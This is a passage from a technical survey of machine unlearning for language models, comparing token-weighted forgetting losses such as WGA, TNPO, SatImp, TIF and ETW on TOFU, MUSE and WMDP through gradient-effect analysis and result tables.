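Every token in an answer also shares the same weight, whatever the value of β. Suppose instead that 49 of the tokens stay at 0.9 and the one that names the author's birthplace falls to 0.0025. The whole answer is again 0.0028 times as likely as before, so its NPO weight is again 0.006. If each token were weighted separately, the birthplace would get 0.006 and the other 49 tokens would get 1. SimNPO has the same problem, since the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.8 in both cases. *CALIBURN* (2026) criticises both losses for this, and also for comparing the current probability with a value that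 stays fixed during training, either p_ref or 1.

Most of those 49 tokens may be ordinary words that need no push at all. Importance weighting tries to solve this problem by weighting each token separately, so that different tokens can be treated differently.

### The G-effect

To find out which updates cause damage, Wang and colleagues needed something finer than a comparison of scores before and after unlearning. Their measure, the G-effect (short for gradient effect), is the dot product with which they tracked GA's over-forgetting. It estimates what a single update does to the model's performance on chosen data. Let L be the forgetting loss and R a risk measure, a number that rises as performance gets worse. By default, R is the negative log-likelihood of the chosen data. A plain gradient step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η times the gradient of L, and if the step is small,

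change in R ≈ −η × (gradient of R) · (gradient of L)

The G-effect is the dot product on the right, so a negative value means that R rises. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a G-effect of −350,000, the lowest that GA reached, one step would raise the loss by about 3.5.

Wang and colleagues compute this product twice at each step, once with R measured on the forget data and once with R measured on other data. For a good forgetting loss, the product is strongly negative on the forget data and zero or above on the other data. The product on other data is closely related to GUARD's score. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) uses the same product to measure the reverse effect, that of retain training on the forget data. When the forget and retain gradients point the same way, a training step that improves the retain loss also lowers the loss on the forget data, which undoes some of the forgetting. The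 product also determines the minimum loss of utility for a given amount of forgetting.

For GA on the forget data, the gradient of L is minus the gradient of R, so the G-effect is minus the squared length of the gradient. It can never be positive, and a value of −350,000 corresponds to a gradient about 590 units long. Before about step 20, GA's effect on the forget data could exceed the damage to other data. Between steps 20 and 40, both values fell sharply, and the damage matched or outweighed the forgetting. Wang and colleagues conclude that the harm comes mainly from excessive unlearning.

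A dot product is a sum over the model's weights, so it can also be split by layer to show where the damage occurs. Under GA, layers 1 to 11 had much larger values than the middle and deep layers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to general knowledge being stored early in the network. The output layer also had a large value that never settled, probably because scaling up this layer keeps lowering a loss that has no lower bound. Under NPO, the output layer's values were negligible.

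The G-effect depends on a first-order approximation, which ignores how the gradient itself changes as the weights move. Wang and colleagues first derive the measure for a whole training run, where the change in R also depends on a matrix that reflects the curvature of the loss, the learning rate and the order of the batches. They drop this matrix by assuming that its eigenvalues are nearly equal, which is reasonable when the learning rate is small. The approximation also requires the unlearned model to stay close to the original, so they recompute the G-effect at every step instead of only once at the start.

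They admit two weaknesses. Dropping the matrix may hide important properties of the model, but keeping it would require estimates of second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large model. The negative log-likelihood may also be a poor measure of a model's knowledge. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, support the second concern with an experiment on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They tuned several unlearning methods until each gave the same loss on the forget data as the retrained model. The resulting models still differed widely in how often they recognised the forgotten digit and in how far their outputs were from the retrained model's.

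Wang and colleagues' benchmark runs used AdamW, which rescales each weight's update, and capped the length of the gradient at 1, so a G-effect ten times larger doesn't mean ten times more damage per step. The sign of the G-effect and the balance between its two values are more trustworthy than its size.

### What the inverse probability does

Wang and colleagues attribute GA's excessive unlearning mainly to the factor 1/p in each token's gradient, which they call the inverse confidence, because it gives the most weight to tokens whose probability is already low and which need the least unlearning. They report that it passed 10^17 around step 30, while the G-effect was falling sharply.

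An inverse probability of 10^17 is less extreme than it looks, because it is for a whole answer. A 50-token answer reaches it when its tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.46, and the model may still produce parts of the answer at that point. Also, as in the toy classifier, the shrinking gradient of p cancels most of the growth in 1/p. *CE-U* (2025) shows the same for the logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The gradient of the GA loss with respect to the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99, 0.5 for a token at 0.5, and 0.99 for a token at 0.01.

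GA therefore pushes hardest on tokens it has already suppressed, about a hundred times harder than on fully memorised ones, but the push on each logit levels off at 1. Even this bounded growth may explain much of the plunge. The G-effect on the forget data is a squared gradient length, so a gradient a hundred times longer makes it ten thousand times larger.

### Three token-wise losses

Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) counteracts 1/p by multiplying each token's log-probability by a power of its own probability:

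WGA loss = sum over tokens of p^α log p

The weight p^α acts as a fixed number at each step. The gradient for one token is then

p^α × (gradient of log p) = p^(α−1) × (gradient of p)

With α = 0, the loss is gradient ascent (GA). With α = 1, the factor 1/p cancels, and with larger α the update fades faster as the token becomes less likely. For α > 0, the gradient on the token's logit has size p^α(1 − p), which is small for a fully memorised token, largest at p = α/(α + 1), and close to zero for a forgotten one.

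Token-wise NPO (TNPO) instead computes NPO's weight, 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β), separately for each token, using that token's probabilities as p and p_ref. By the chain rule, summing the NPO loss over the tokens gives the same gradient. The table compares the push each loss puts on the logit of a token that the original model gave a probability of 0.99.

| Current probability | GA | WGA, α = 1 | WGA, α = 5 | TNPO, β = 4 |
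|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.059 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.090 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

When p_ref is close to 1 and the two exponents are equal, TNPO's weight is WGA's weight multiplied by a number between 1 and 2, so the two losses have nearly the same shape. They differ much more on tokens to which the original model gave a low probability. For a token with an original probability of 0.2, TNPO starts with a weight of 1, while WGA with α = 5 starts with a weight of 0.0003 and has almost no effect on the token. As with NPO and SimNPO, the reference should matter little on TOFU, because the original model has memorised the answers.

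With a small β, TNPO behaves like GA, just as NPO does. At β = 0.1, Wang and colleagues saw the G-effect on other data drop sharply in the last five or so steps. Their third loss, weighted token-wise NPO (WTNPO), multiplies TNPO's weight by WGA's:

w = 2p^(β+α) / (p^β + p_ref^β)

This steadied the training at β = 0.1, though it also weakened the forgetting.

Anyone who implements WGA must decide whether the gradient also flows through the weight. *Learning What to Forget* treats p^α log p as an ordinary function of p, which has a minimum of −1/(eα) at p = e^(−1/α). An optimiser minimising this function would stop at p = 0.37 for α = 1 and p = 0.82 for α = 5, and would push the probability back up if it fell any lower. Wang and colleagues used α values of 5 and 7 and ended with almost no extractable text. That would be impossible if every token still had a probability above 0.8, so they must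 have held the weight fixed.

### Why the unit of weighting matters

Wang and colleagues turned to token-wise weights after examining how NPO weights each example. NPO's gradient is a weighted sum of GA gradients, so they could compare each example's weight with its G-effect under GA. Larger weights tended to go to examples that did little harm to other data, which helps to explain why NPO preserves more than GA. But many of these examples also contributed little to forgetting. Some harmless examples that would have produced a lot of forgetting got small weights, and some very harmful ones got weights of 0.4 to 0.6 at β = 1. These errors were more common early in training.

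The weights TNPO gives to single tokens are hard to interpret. One TOFU answer states that an author received "the illustrious Irwin Literary Prize". TNPO gave small weights to the opening pieces of "illustrious" and "Irwin" and a fairly large one to "his". Wang and colleagues could not tell whether this was a flaw in the weighting or a difference between how models and people read. The formula suggests that the model had already forgotten much of the prize's name, because every token starts with a weight of 1 and its weight becomes small only when its probability has fallen well below the original. The weights reflect how much forgetting remains, so they are a poor guide to which words state the fact.

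Yang and colleagues used the WGA weight throughout and changed only how widely it was shared. Each token either kept its own weight or received an average taken over a group of tokens within the answer, the whole answer, or the whole training batch. Finer units generally gave a better balance between forgetting and retention. With weights averaged over answers or batches, raising the exponent still protected the retain set, but forgetting declined markedly. This is better evidence for token-wise weighting than a comparison of WGA with NPO, because those two losses also differ in their formula and their reference. Later losses keep the token-wise form but calculate the weight differently. SatImp, from Yang and colleagues, gives more weight to tokens of middling probability, and *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) bases its weights on entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty.

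### Results on TOFU

Wang and colleagues compared the losses on the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1.5 and on Llama-2-7B. Each run lasted five epochs and included a retain term that uses KL divergence to penalise changes in the model's predictions on the retain data. They tested retention on 400 questions not used in unlearning. After tuning, they set α to 5 for WGA, β to 0.5 for NPO and β to 4 for TNPO on the two smaller splits. For the 10% split, they raised α to 7 and TNPO's β to 5. Each cell in the table below gives ES on retained data, which should be high, followed by ES on forget data, which should be low.

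| Method | Llama-2-7B, 1% | Llama-2-7B, 5% | Llama-2-7B, 10% | Phi-1.5, 1% | Phi-1.5, 5% | Phi-1.5, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.828 / 0.804 | 0.828 / 0.774 | 0.828 / 0.831 | 0.443 / 0.597 | 0.443 / 0.562 | 0.443 / 0.480 |
| GA | 0.430 / 0.057 | 0.030 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.110 / 0.053 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| NPO | 0.476 / 0.122 | 0.175 / 0.076 | 0.130 / 0.139 | 0.273 / 0.092 | 0.088 / 0.127 | 0.086 / 0.096 |
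| WGA | 0.670 / 0.082 | 0.471 / 0.005 | 0.664 / 0.029 | 0.363 / 0.034 | 0.298 / 0.018 | 0.347 / 0.000 |
| TNPO | 0.517 / 0.034 | 0.502 / 0.016 | 0.453 / 0.019 | 0.335 / 0.037 | 0.170 / 0.013 | 0.209 / 0.016 |
| WTNPO | 0.670 / 0.081 | 0.460 / 0.006 | 0.500 / 0.028 | 0.412 / 0.029 | 0.219 / 0.018 | 0.297 / 0.005 |

All three token-wise losses beat NPO on both scores in every setting. On the 10% splits, NPO left about as much extractable text on the forget data as on the retained data, so it had damaged the model without forgetting selectively. WGA retained the most on both 10% splits. WTNPO retained more than TNPO in five of the six settings, but forgot more in only three. Wang and colleagues recommend WGA as the default because it has only one hyperparameter to tune and generally performs well. However, NPO scores better than WGA on FQ for Llama-2-7B at 5% and 10%, though worse on ES.

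To compare forgetting at similar performance on retained data, Wang and colleagues mixed each unlearned model's weights with the original model's until that performance was nearly back to its old level, then measured how much forgetting remained. On Llama-2-7B at 10%, the lowest ES on forget data across the settings they tried was 0.539 for NPO, 0.148 for TNPO and 0.016 for WGA, with ES on retained data between about 0.75 and 0.78. More than half of NPO's forgetting therefore depended on damage to the rest of the model, while almost all of WGA's remained.

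These tuning runs also show that the G-effect is a limited guide to settings. From its plots, Wang and colleagues preferred a fairly small α for WGA and found β = 1 very promising for TNPO, but tuning with the retain term led to values of 4 to 7. The scores also did not change smoothly. On Llama-2-7B at 10%, WGA's ES on forget data was 0.536 at α = 1, 0.016 at α = 4 and 0.129 at α = 5, so small differences between the token-wise losses may be noise.

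NPO's poor results also depend partly on how Wang and colleagues set it up. Yang and colleagues ran both methods on the same splits, using an ordinary retain loss with a tuned weight. For Llama-2-7B at 10%, ES on retained data was 0.642 for NPO, compared with 0.130 in Wang and colleagues' runs, and 0.647 for WGA, close to its earlier score. WGA still forgot more in all six of Yang and colleagues' settings. For Llama-2-7B at 10%, its ES on forget data was 0.003, against 0.095 for NPO. WGA's advantage in forgetting is therefore more dependable than its large advantage in retention.

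ES may make losses of this kind look more effective than they are. It follows the model's most likely token at each step, so a token's probability only has to fall until another token overtakes it. WGA with α = 5 stops lowering the probability at roughly that point. A token left at a probability of 0.3 no longer counts toward ES but will still appear in nearly a third of sampled answers.

*Learning What to Forget* tests this by tuning every method separately and scoring the results with a language model that judges answers to reworded questions. The final score is the percentage drop in the judge's score on forget questions minus the percentage drop on retain questions. On TOFU's 10% split with an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model, WGA scored 62.1, NPO 43.0 and SimNPO 62.8. On RWKU, a benchmark about forgetting real public figures, WGA scored 51.9, SimNPO 22.1 and NPO 8.5. WGA, the token-wise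 loss, clearly beat NPO on both benchmarks, but SimNPO, which uses one weight per answer, matched it on TOFU. In a test on a smaller model, WGA scored 41.5, slightly more than the 39.5 for GA applied only to the tokens that carry the fact. Fading the push seems to matter at least as much as choosing the right tokens.

The ranking reverses with default settings. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, ran eleven existing methods on TOFU with OpenUnlearning's default settings, using three sizes of Llama-3 model and all three splits. NPO beat WGA in all nine combinations on a score that combines forgetting and utility, averaging 0.561 to WGA's 0.483. WGA mostly forgot too little on TOFU, but the same defaults made it forget too much on the MUSE news articles. Its VerbMem fell to 7.9, far below the retrained model's 20.2, and its KnowMem on the retain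 set was only 22.8, compared with 49.6 for NPO. WGA can do better than NPO, but a single setting doesn't transfer well from short answers about invented authors to long news articles.

### Why these losses still need retain data

The token-wise losses reduce the damage that each update does but do not eliminate it. Wang and colleagues found that the G-effect on other data stayed negative overall for every forgetting loss they studied. TNPO's values were close to zero, but small amounts of damage add up over many steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that all of these losses need a retain term in practice.

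They tested three such terms, with NPO as the forgetting loss: the ordinary training loss on retain data, the KL penalty, and a term that kept the model's internal activations on retain data close to those of the original model. The activation term behaved erratically. The other two protected the retained data, and the KL penalty had the stronger effect, so Wang and colleagues used it in their TOFU runs. They based this choice on the G-effect with a single forgetting loss and didn't compare the final scores that each term produces.

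Neither WGA nor NPO forgot selectively on WMDP when Yang and colleagues tested them with "forget-only regularization", which appears to mean training without retain data. WGA reduced accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 64.6% to 24.7%, about the level of guessing, but it also reduced MMLU accuracy from 58.5% to 29.6%, which is close to guessing. NPO kept MMLU accuracy at 56.1% but left biosecurity accuracy at 52.6%.

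A retain term protects other data, but it does not stop forgetting from going too far. Luong and Chen varied the learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.00005 on TOFU's 5% split with a one-billion-parameter model. PrivLeak rose from −100 to +54 for WGA and to +52 for NPO, so both methods went from forgetting too little to forgetting too much. In a longer run of 20 epochs at twice the default learning rate, NPO settled at +24 while WGA kept rising to +52. WGA's weight becomes very small but never reaches zero, so more training keeps lowering the probabilities slightly. AdamW may add to this by enlarging updates whose gradients have become small.

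WGA's best combined score in the learning-rate test was 0.692, higher than the retrained model's 0.641, but it came at a PrivLeak of +54. A developer who tuned WGA by the combined score alone would choose a model that had forgotten too much.

WGA also doesn't train the model to give a particular replacement for the old answer. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) raises this objection and argues that WGA reduces over-forgetting but doesn't control how much related knowledge is lost or how the model replies afterwards. When a token's probability falls, the difference goes to whichever other tokens the model already ranks highly, which may be nonsense or a close synonym of the forgotten fact.

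## Which tokens should get the most weight?

WGA and TNPO weight a token by how well the model still remembers it, regardless of the token's meaning. One TOFU question asks which universities the fictional author Hina Ameen attended to study geology. The answer is that she took her first degree at the University of Karachi and her later ones at the University of Cambridge. Words in the answer such as "completed" and "obtain" would fit a sentence about anyone's degrees, so a model that lost only "Karachi" and "Cambridge" would have forgotten the answer.

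Yang and colleagues use this example to distinguish two reasons for giving a token more weight. Saturation weighting favours tokens that the model still remembers and reduces their weight as the model forgets them. Importance weighting favours tokens that convey the fact.

### Weights from hand-made labels

To test importance weighting, Yang and colleagues labelled the tokens in TOFU's answers as important or unimportant. Four members of the team reviewed each question-answer pair, and a label stood if at least half of them agreed. Two votes out of four were enough, so the labels include tokens on which the reviewers were evenly split. The importance weight is

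w = 1 − c for an important token, and c for any other token

The default c is 0.3, so "Karachi" gets a weight of 0.7 and "completed" gets 0.3 throughout training. The saturation weight instead follows the token's current probability p:

w = p / (p + τ)

With τ at its default of 1, the weight is 0.50 when p is 0.99, 0.33 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.1.

Yang and colleagues' text and their printed results disagree about which weighting retains more. The text describes saturation as notably better at retention and importance as more thorough at forgetting. The results for TOFU's 1% split, given here as ES on retained data followed by ES on forget data, show the reverse on both counts:

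| Weighting | Phi-1.5 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.166 / 0.045 | 0.408 / 0.092 |
| Saturation | 0.128 / 0.006 | 0.386 / 0.057 |
| The two weights multiplied | 0.171 / 0.033 | 0.428 / 0.065 |

The importance figures match the appendix results for training without a retain loss, but the text may be describing runs that had one. With a retain loss on the 10% split, importance weighting scored 0.320 on Llama-2-7B's retained data, while a simplified saturation weight, p itself, scored 0.647. Both left almost nothing to extract from the forget set. Saturation weighting retains much more than importance weighting with a retain loss, but slightly less in the 1% runs without one. The table also weakens the claim that combining the two weights improves on either alone, because their product retained the most but forgot less than saturation weighting did.

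The hand labels can be used to measure how much it helps to know which tokens matter. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to forget only the labelled tokens of the 1% split, ES on retained data was 0.621, up from 0.528 with equal weight on all tokens, and forgetting was unchanged. On the 10% split, retention rose from 0.263 to 0.308, less than half of what the weight p achieved. The labels gave no gain on Phi-1.5's 1% split, and adding them to NPO on Llama-2-7B's 10% split made both retention and forgetting slightly worse.

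These gains are small, probably because the weight on a labelled token never decreases. The loss keeps lowering the probability of "Cambridge" long after the model has stopped producing it, and the resulting damage seems to outweigh the benefit of sparing the other words.

### Replacing the labels with probabilities

Nobody can label a large forget set by hand, so Yang and colleagues looked for a substitute. They ranked the tokens in each answer by probability throughout training and found that the important ones tended to rank low. They therefore simplified both weights:

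simple saturation: w = p^β

simple importance: w = (1 − p)^β

The simple saturation weight is WGA's weight with its exponent renamed. The simple importance weight depends on the assumption that unlikely tokens carry the fact. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* tests this assumption against the hand labels. Its score is the chance that a weighting ranks a random important token above a random unimportant one, so guessing scores 0.5. The weight 1 − p scored 0.66. WGA and TNPO scored 0.5 or lower, so their success does not come from finding the important tokens.

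Unlike the hand-made weight, the simple importance weight rises as p falls, so it pushes harder on a token the more the model has forgotten it. The push on a token's logit is (1 − p)^(β+1), which for β = 1 is 0.0001 at a probability of 0.99 and 0.81 at a probability of 0.1. Training therefore starts very slowly on memorised tokens and then turns into gradient ascent, with nothing to stop it.

### How sharp the weights should be

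The exponent β controls how sharply the weights differ between tokens. At β = 0.01 every weight is close to 1 and both losses are nearly plain GA. Yang and colleagues varied it on Llama-2-7B with a retain loss. Each cell gives ES on retained data, then on forget data:

| β | p^β, 1% split | p^β, 10% split | (1 − p)^β, 1% split | (1 − p)^β, 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.440 / 0.060 | 0.258 / 0.000 | 0.440 / 0.075 | 0.178 / 0.000 |
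| 0.1 | 0.503 / 0.055 | 0.506 / 0.000 | 0.425 / 0.111 | 0.206 / 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.760 / 0.055 | 0.647 / 0.003 | 0.511 / 0.222 | 0.226 / 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.805 / 0.068 | 0.673 / 0.002 | 0.530 / 0.310 | 0.235 / 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.823 / 0.097 | 0.625 / 0.025 | 0.729 / 0.558 | 0.286 / 0.000 |

Up to an exponent of about 2, sharper saturation weights preserved far more retained data and reduced forgetting only slightly. The importance weight did badly on both splits. It left much of the forget set intact on the 1% split, but erased the forget set along with most of the retained data on the 10% split. The length of training probably explains the difference. With batches of 16 and five epochs, the 1% split allows only about 15 updates, too few for the slow start to end, while the 10% split allows 125.

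Yang and colleagues also tried hard selection, which gives some tokens a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. On the 1% split, training on the 90% of tokens with the highest probabilities gave an ES of 0.760 on retained data, the same as the soft weight p, but an ES of 0.167 on the forget data, against 0.055 for the soft weight. Training on the top 70% left the forget ES at 0.837, so the model had forgotten almost nothing. The GA push on a token's logit is 1 − p, so the tokens the model remembers best barely move. Hard selection had removed the less certain tokens, which would have moved more.

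When Yang and colleagues used hard selection, keeping only the most probable tokens, training became smoother and went through three visible stages. The model first forgot the target data quickly, then recovered some of the retained data, and finally collapsed as further forgetting damaged everything else. Sharp changes in the gradient marked the boundaries between stages, so a developer may be able to stop in the middle stage by watching the training curves, without needing a retrained model.

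Yang and colleagues prefer token-wise weights because of results such as those for p^β with β = 0.7 on the 10% split, where the scores were 0.631 / 0.172 with one weight per batch, 0.728 / 0.183 per answer, 0.605 / 0.001 per group of tokens and 0.660 / 0.001 per token. Without a retain loss, however, token weights reduced retention on that split to zero, while answer weights kept it at 0.175. They acknowledge that their token-wise losses over-forget in this setting.

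### SatImp

SatImp (short for saturation-importance) multiplies the two simple weights:

w = p^β₁ × (1 − p)^β₂

The weight is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and largest at p = β₁ / (β₁ + β₂). On TOFU, Yang and colleagues set β₁ = 5 and β₂ = 1, so the peak is at 5/6, or about 0.83. The last column multiplies the weight by 1 − p to give the size of the gradient on the token's logit.

| Token probability p | p^5 | 1 − p | SatImp weight | Push on the logit |
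|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.590 | 0.10 | 0.059 | 0.006 |
| 0.83 | 0.402 | 0.17 | 0.067 | 0.011 |
| 0.7 | 0.168 | 0.30 | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.70 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | 0.90 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

SatImp gives the most weight to tokens that the model has partly forgotten and almost none once a token's probability falls to about 0.3. Like WGA with a large exponent, it can therefore leave a token likely enough to appear in sampled answers even though ES no longer counts it. No token gets a weight above 0.067, so the forget loss is much weaker overall than WGA's. This may explain some of SatImp's better retention when a retain loss is present.

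The TOFU comparison, with a retain loss, shows the same trade-off. Cells again give ES on retained data, then on forget data:

| Method | Llama-2-7B, 1% | Llama-2-7B, 5% | Llama-2-7B, 10% | Phi-1.5, 1% | Phi-1.5, 5% | Phi-1.5, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.760 / 0.055 | 0.665 / 0.000 | 0.647 / 0.003 | 0.584 / 0.049 | 0.522 / 0.037 | 0.466 / 0.028 |
| SatImp | 0.803 / 0.058 | 0.688 / 0.003 | 0.667 / 0.015 | 0.608 / 0.046 | 0.541 / 0.043 | 0.471 / 0.041 |

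SatImp retained slightly more in all six settings and forgot slightly less in five. The Llama-2-7B comparison also depends on WGA's exponent. Yang and colleagues list it as 2, but their Llama figures match the runs with an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 2, WGA scored 0.673 / 0.002 on the 10% split, better than SatImp on both measures, and roughly matched it on the 1% split.

SatImp doesn't do better on forget quality (FQ) either. With Phi-1.5 on the 5% split, FQ was 0.04 for WGA and 0.0002 for SatImp. With Llama-2-7B on the 10% split, SatImp's FQ was lower than that of the model before unlearning. Yang and colleagues argue that FQ is a poor target because a model that has forgotten more than the retrained model also scores badly. That may have happened here, since ES on the forget data was close to zero. If so, SatImp suits someone who wants to erase the knowledge rather than imitate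 a retrained model.

In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, whether WGA or SatImp did better depended on the model. On TOFU's 10% split, WGA had higher forget quality (FQ) on Llama-3.2 1B and 3B, and SatImp had higher FQ on Llama-2-7B. Both scored well below the 0.05 threshold on all three models.

Yang and colleagues' WMDP test without retain data shows the limits of reweighting most clearly:

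| Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.6% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| GA | 24.7% | 24.3% | 24.7% |
| WGA | 24.7% | 26.2% | 29.6% |
| RMU | 24.8% | 29.6% | 31.9% |
| SatImp | 24.7% | 24.6% | 32.0% |

SatImp lowered the hazardous-knowledge scores to 25%, the level of guessing, but like WGA it did not forget selectively. MMLU fell from 58.5% to 32.0%, and because guessing gives 25% there too, the model kept only about a fifth of its above-chance accuracy.

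SatImp did much better with a retain loss. Its accuracy was 26.0% on biosecurity, 28.2% on cybersecurity and 53.9% on MMLU, compared with 25.9%, 29.9% and 48.1% for WGA. RMU kept slightly more MMLU accuracy, at 55.2%, but its biosecurity accuracy was 34.9%. Yang and colleagues say WMDP's retain set comes from MMLU, so if the retain loss used questions like those in the test, the MMLU scores overstate what the model kept. They also reused their TOFU settings for every method, so the methods might all do better with settings tuned for WMDP.

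### Choosing tokens by their content

SatImp infers a token's importance from its probability. Targeted Information Forgetting (TIF), which Zhou, Qiang and colleagues propose in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, instead uses a separate model to divide each forget answer into unwanted words, which carry the private or copyrighted content, and general words, which the unlearned model should keep.

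Zhou and colleagues tried two ways of separating unwanted words from general ones. The first uses DistilBERT, a small language model trained to fill in blanks, to predict each word of the answer from the question and the rest of the answer. Words it predicts correctly count as general, and the rest as unwanted. The second gives ChatGPT the question and answer and asks it to list the unwanted words. For a sentence about an author's birthplace, it lists the city and country but not the author's name. ChatGPT gave the better balance between forgetting and utility on TOFU, but it could not handle the MUSE books, where a single forget sample runs to about 175,000 words, so they used DistilBERT for MUSE. *Learning What to Forget* objects that this kind of annotation is costly at scale and raises its own privacy concerns because it passes the text to another model.

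On TOFU's 5% split, NPO reduced model utility from 0.76 to 0.11. When Zhou and colleagues applied NPO only to the unwanted words, the model still lost 74% of its utility. The loss on the general words rose during training even though the forget loss was no longer applied to them, which suggests that lowering the probability of a few words also worsens the model's predictions of the words around them.

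TIF therefore replaces the loss as well as the selection. Its preservation loss is the ordinary training loss on the general words, which teaches the model to keep producing them. Its logit preference loss pushes down the unwanted words:

logit preference loss = −(2/β) log σ( β × average of (z_ref − z) )

Here z is the logit of an unwanted token, z_ref is its logit under the original model, and the average runs over the unwanted tokens in the answer. If d is the average drop so far and n is the number of unwanted tokens, the push on each token's logit is

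(1/n) × 2 / (1 + e^(βd))

The weight in the logit preference loss starts at 1/n and shrinks as the logits fall, much as NPO's weight shrinks with the probability ratio. But NPO's push on a token's logit also includes the factor 1 − p, so it barely moves a fully memorised token, whereas the logit preference loss pushes such a token at full strength from the start. NPO also raises the logits of competing tokens in proportion to their probabilities, which makes the target token less likely, while the logit preference loss has no direct effect on competing tokens. However, lowering every logit by the same amount reduces the logit preference loss without changing any probability.

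On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, the full method reached an FQ above 0.9 on all three splits. It preserved more than 85% of the model's utility on the 1% and 5% splits and 70% on the 10% split. Adding the word selection to the older losses GA, NPO and SimNPO usually raised utility at a similar FQ, but GA still failed completely on the 10% split. Zhou and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, report each method at the epoch where its FQ peaked.

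The results on the MUSE news articles, with a retain loss, are more mixed:

| Model | VerbMem, forget set | KnowMem, forget set | PrivLeak | KnowMem, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 63.7 | −99.8 | 54.6 |
| Retrained | 19.8 | 31.7 | 0.0 | 55.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 45.0 | 109.6 | 42.4 |
| SimNPO | 35.3 | 53.0 | −97.2 | 45.8 |
| TIF | 29.4 | 54.7 | −6.1 | 43.7 |

TIF's PrivLeak is by far the closest to zero, but the model still scored 54.7 on KnowMem for the forget set, which means it could answer most questions about the articles. Without a retain loss, TIF reduced utility to zero on both the news articles and the books. The preservation loss uses only words from the forget set, and on forget sets this large those words were not an adequate substitute for real retain data.

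### Choosing tokens by the model's uncertainty

A token's probability shows how likely the model thinks one word is, but not what it expects instead. Entropy measures this by taking into account the whole distribution over possible next tokens:

H = −(sum over all tokens v of p(v) log p(v))

Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.5. If one other token has the remaining probability, the entropy is 0.69. If a hundred other tokens share it equally, the entropy is 3.0. SatImp gives the correct token the same weight in both cases.

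The method in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, called entropy-guided token weighting (ETW), gives a token in an answer of n tokens the weight

w = n × H / (sum of H over the answer)

The reasoning is that many names could follow "was born in", so the model's prediction there is uncertain, while after "the University" the next word is almost certain to be "of". Raising the temperature used to compute the probabilities spreads the weight more evenly. When the weightings were compared with Yang and colleagues' hand labels, ETW scored at least 0.06 higher than any other. For an author who wrote mostly in the genre "Love Inspired", only ETW, of the weightings tested, singled out the genre. Weightings that use a grammar parser to select nouns or named entities also marked "author" and the author's name, though the question had already supplied both.

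ETW's weights average 1 within each answer, so it moves the push between tokens without reducing the total as the model forgets. On TOFU's 10% split, it compared with the other losses as follows. Each cell gives FQ and the percentage of model utility lost:

| Method | Llama-3.2, 1 billion | Llama-3.2, 3 billion | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.09 / 6.6% | 0.08 / 4.3% | 0.47 / 6.3% |
| WGA | 0.005 / 5.4% | below 0.001 / 2.6% | below 0.001 / 1.7% |
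| SatImp | 0.001 / 5.3% | below 0.001 / 3.2% | below 0.001 / 2.5% |
| ETW | 0.32 / 3.5% | 0.47 / 3.7% | 0.01 / 1.8% |

On the two smaller models, ETW reached the best forget quality (FQ) and lost less utility than NPO. On Llama-2-7B, ETW failed the 0.05 FQ threshold, while NPO passed it easily. The best temperature changed with the size of the forget set. The settings for every method were chosen using a score that includes FQ, which requires a retrained model for comparison.

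A second test measured the average probability that models gave the labelled words. On the smallest model's 10% split, it was 0.957 for the original model and 0.415 for the retrained model. ETW also reached 0.415, compared with 0.422 for WGA, 0.499 for SatImp and 0.568 for NPO. On WMDP, the gains were slight. Each method was tuned so that its MMLU score fell from 45% to about 35%. Biosecurity accuracy was then 36.5% for ETW, 37.3% for NPO and 40.6% for SatImp, and selecting named entities did as well as ETW.

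*ALTER* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also sorts tokens by entropy but draws the opposite conclusion. It treats high-entropy tokens as the structure of the language, giving "however" and "therefore" as examples, and low-entropy tokens as the knowledge to remove.

ALTER also changes which weights training updates. It builds on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A. ALTER uses one shared A and several Bs, one for each subdomain of the forget set and one for the retain set. High-entropy tokens update only the shared A, and low-entropy tokens go to a single B. The forget loss lowers the probability of the unwanted token and raises that of the next most likely one, and a further penalty keeps A stable on high-entropy tokens. ALTER sorts tokens by Tsallis entropy, (1 − sum of p^q)/(q − 1),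 a variant of H whose parameter q adjusts how much the common and rare tokens count. After training, the model still computes each token's entropy as it runs and uses it to decide which Bs to apply.

Chen and colleagues tested ALTER on WMDP with two models. Cells give accuracy on biosecurity, cybersecurity and MMLU:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.2 / 45.3 / 62.1 | 64.4 / 44.3 / 58.5 |
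| NPO with a retain loss | 56.2 / 33.1 / 51.9 | 63.5 / 43.1 / 58.0 |
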